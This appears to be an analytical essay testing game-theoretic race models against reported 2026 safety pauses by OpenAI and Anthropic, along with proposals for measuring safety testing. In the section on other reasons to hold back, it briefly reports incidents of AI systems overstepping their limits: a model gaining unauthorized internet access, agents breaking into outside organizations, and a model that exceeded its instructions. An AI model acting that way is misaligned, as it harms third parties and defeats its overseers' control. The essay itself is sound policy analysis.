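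Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. Discussion of a joint slowdown continued. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* described Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. It predicted that getting all the leading developers to agree would be difficult.

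On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to improve later ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Hours later, OpenAI called for shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

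### How the predictions fared

Anthropic's delay is the strongest evidence against the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, since the company didn't make it conditional on anyone else. The strength of that evidence depends on how far the delay sets Anthropic back. In Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei says the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay is half of it. But Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports will make up for some of the lost time.

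The stag hunt fits the developers' conduct only in part. Altman quickly matched the pledge on evaluators, which fits because evaluators provide the kind of assurance that players in a stag hunt need. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains of making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A player in a stag hunt who doubts its rivals should keep racing, but OpenAI paused in September without that knowledge, at what it calls "a real competitive cost".

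Amodei's preferred remedy also fits the stag hunt imperfectly. He wants legislation because he thinks only a law can ensure wide compliance. If the developers only lacked trust in one another, evaluators might be enough. One would expect him to demand enforcement if he thought some rival would race even after everyone else had slowed down.

The pacing model fits the timing, since the calls to slow down followed a summer of alarming incidents. It also fits the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic, usually seen as the leaders, were the ones to pause. But the evidence on actual speed counts against it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.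 Anthropic might have slowed since the summer and still be ahead of its 2025 pace, so a yearly comparison can't show whether the talk of pacing had any effect.

Selection fits the evidence worst so far. Anthropic has promoted itself as a careful company for years, and in November it completed the largest initial share offering on record, raising about 81 billion dollars. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay. However, one day's price also reflects other news, and a company that does well for a few years can still fall behind competitors later. Selection might also favour companies with a reputation for care, whether or not their conduct matches it.

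### Other reasons to hold back

A developer can pause for reasons that have nothing to do with cooperation.

| Explanation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security failures | OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which a model got unauthorized internet access | Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay |
| Legal exposure | The agents broke into outside organizations, which could sue | It explains tighter testing better than a delay in training a new model |
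| Reputation | Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after listing its shares | It works only if investors and customers reward caution |
| Low cost | The delay is short and some research continues | Rivals are close enough for six weeks to matter |

Security failures explain OpenAI's September pause well. A company that can't keep a model off the internet has to fix the problem for its own sake, almost regardless of its rivals' plans. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is similar, because customers don't want a product that exceeds its instructions. In both cases the market already rewards safety, an incentive that race models leave out of the choice between Safe and Fast.

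Part of Anthropic's delay may belong in the same group. One stated purpose is to protect the new model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Suppose a delay costs a developer 0.2 in expected profit and lowers by one percentage point the chance of a theft that would cost it 30. The delay saves the developer 0.3 in expected theft losses, which is more than the 0.2 it costs, so the developer would delay even if it cared only about profit and expected every rival to race. The delay would then not be evidence against a prisoner's dilemma over other kinds of safety work. Anthropic's other stated purpose, improving the model's alignment, benefits outsiders more.

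Reputation is harder to separate from sincere concern because it rewards the same conduct. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers saw Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of the share offering. Others suspect that established companies want rules that would protect them from competition. The delay could still be real and useful under either motive, but a company acting on them would choose visible forms of restraint and maintain them only as long as its audience approved.

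Legal exposure is probably the least tested of the four. Lawyers' advice rarely becomes public, and a company has good reason to describe a precaution as a matter of principle rather than admit that it might be sued.

### Competition that rewards safety

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few did so, he writes, the other companies became much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Amodei is an interested party, and the mechanism works only for practices that recruits can see. It could encourage companies to publish safety policies, but they could still cut an internal test that nobody outside knows about.

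Aviation has a longer record. For *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Hunt (2020) interviewed experts about how competition had affected the industry's use of AI. He found limited evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Partly because of extensive regulation, companies were investing in AI safety research and technical standards and were reluctant to use AI where a failure could bring down an aircraft.

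Aircraft manufacturers and airlines compete hard, so rivalry alone can't be enough to erode safety. Their payoffs differ from those in a race model because a crash is public, investigators usually find the cause, and the company responsible loses orders. Regulators also must certify an aircraft before anyone can sell it, so a manufacturer gains little by skipping a required test. If AI developers faced similar penalties and checks, the same models would predict more caution from them.

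The comparison is limited because airlines could be cautious about AI by continuing to fly without it, whereas an AI company that declines to build AI has no business. Aviation also faces competitive pressure. Boeing rushed the development of the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Hunt's evidence suggests that strong rivalry and good safety can coexist under certain rules, but that safety can lapse when a company finds a way around them.

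### Data for a proper test

The basic prediction of a race model is that developers do less safety work when a rival is close. In the one-shot model of Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, a leader whose lead grows from one month to two doubles its safety level, up to full safety, if nothing else changes.

To test this, a researcher could record the hours of safety testing for each release and estimate

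hours = firm's usual level + b × lead over nearest rival + c × capability of the model

The game-theoretic models predict that b is positive. The researcher would need to include capability, because more dangerous AI models need more tests. The researcher would also need to know what each test covered, to avoid mistaking automation for neglect.

Even with these data, cause and effect could run in both directions. A developer that skimps on testing releases its model sooner and so appears to have a larger lead, which would make b look smaller than it is. Researchers can address this by studying surprise releases. Suppose a developer has scheduled 400 hours of tests when a rival unexpectedly launches a better model. If the developer then completes only 300, and developers not surprised this way usually complete about 390 of 400, competition probably accounts for most of the missing hours.

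Other useful records would include how often tests led a company to postpone a release, how often managers granted exceptions, and when staff began using each model internally. Companies have reasons to keep all of these private. Rivals could use testing schedules to predict releases, and a low figure could embarrass the company or help someone suing it. Publishing a measure also gives companies a reason to pad it with hours of easy testing that finds nothing. A company that discloses alone takes on these disadvantages while its rivals learn from it, so disclosure can itself be a small prisoner's dilemma.

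Recent events suggest that the obstacles can sometimes be overcome. OpenAI has begun publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite calling the figures competitively sensitive. METR's review of Anthropic shows that outsiders can study internal data and publish a conclusion without releasing the data. Embedded evaluators at several companies could collect testing hours in the same format, pool them, and publish only the relationship between testing hours and how close rivals are.

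### Prediction or hindsight

A single race model with fixed numbers can fail a test. The evolutionary model did, when its predicted drop in unsafe play didn't appear among human players. Race models as a family are unfalsifiable, because someone can find one to fit whatever developers do. Cutting corners can be explained as a prisoner's dilemma, and a pause as a stag hunt or a response to a greater hazard.

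Fudenberg and Koh's paper on the pacing model is dated 24 September 2026 and opens with Amodei's essay, so it can't have predicted the essay or the pauses before it. The model can also explain almost any timing unless the values of its main variables are fixed in advance. Nobody observes the hazard that each company perceives or how fast safety work could advance, and Amodei's reasoning suggests that the potential speed of safety work has changed. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the AI models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. A company's speed is ambiguous too, because the pacing model measures it against the fastest possible pace. If AI assistance doubles that pace, a company can hold back and still move faster than it did a year ago.

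*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* states that it fits its model to an assumed level of racing. It assumes that three laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the effect of a head start so that the equations reproduce that figure. In the fitted model, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. But the assumed level of racing fixes only the product of the prize share and the effect of a head start. Halving the prize share and doubling that effect would fit just as well, and a one-year head start would then multiply the odds by about 6. The model therefore can't show whether laboratories race because the prize is large or because a lead is decisive.

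Once fitted, however, the model predicts that the share spent on capability research will be 11 per cent with two laboratories and 95 per cent with four or five. If one of three comparable laboratories dropped out and the other two kept their share at half, the calibration would be wrong.

The older models come closer to having predicted developers' conduct. Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that the usual incentives for safety would be weaker in AI and that developers would need ways to trust one another's commitments. Seven years later, Anthropic replaced an unconditional pledge with one that depends partly on its competitors. The prediction succeeded qualitatively, but this isn't an independent test, because Anthropic's staff know this literature and Askell later joined the company. People who have read about collective action problems may describe a decision in those terms even if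 they made it for other reasons.

How strongly an event favours one model over another depends on the ratio of the probabilities the two models give it. Suppose someone thinks the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are equally likely, and puts the probability of a short, well-publicized delay at 30 per cent under the first and 40 per cent under the second. Seeing the delay raises the probability of the stag hunt only from 50 to 57 per cent. Now suppose two leading companies stop, evaluators confirm that both have done so, and neither resumes for six months, although there is no penalty for resuming. If the probability of this is 2 per cent under the prisoner's dilemma and 20 per cent under the stag hunt, seeing it would raise the probability of the stag hunt from 50 to 91 per cent.

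A smaller test will come in January 2027, and anyone can write down a prediction beforehand. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If a rival releases a much stronger model before January, and Anthropic starts training on schedule without having met its safety goals, competition will be the most likely reason. If Anthropic extends the delay while rivals pull ahead, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma will be much harder to defend as a model.
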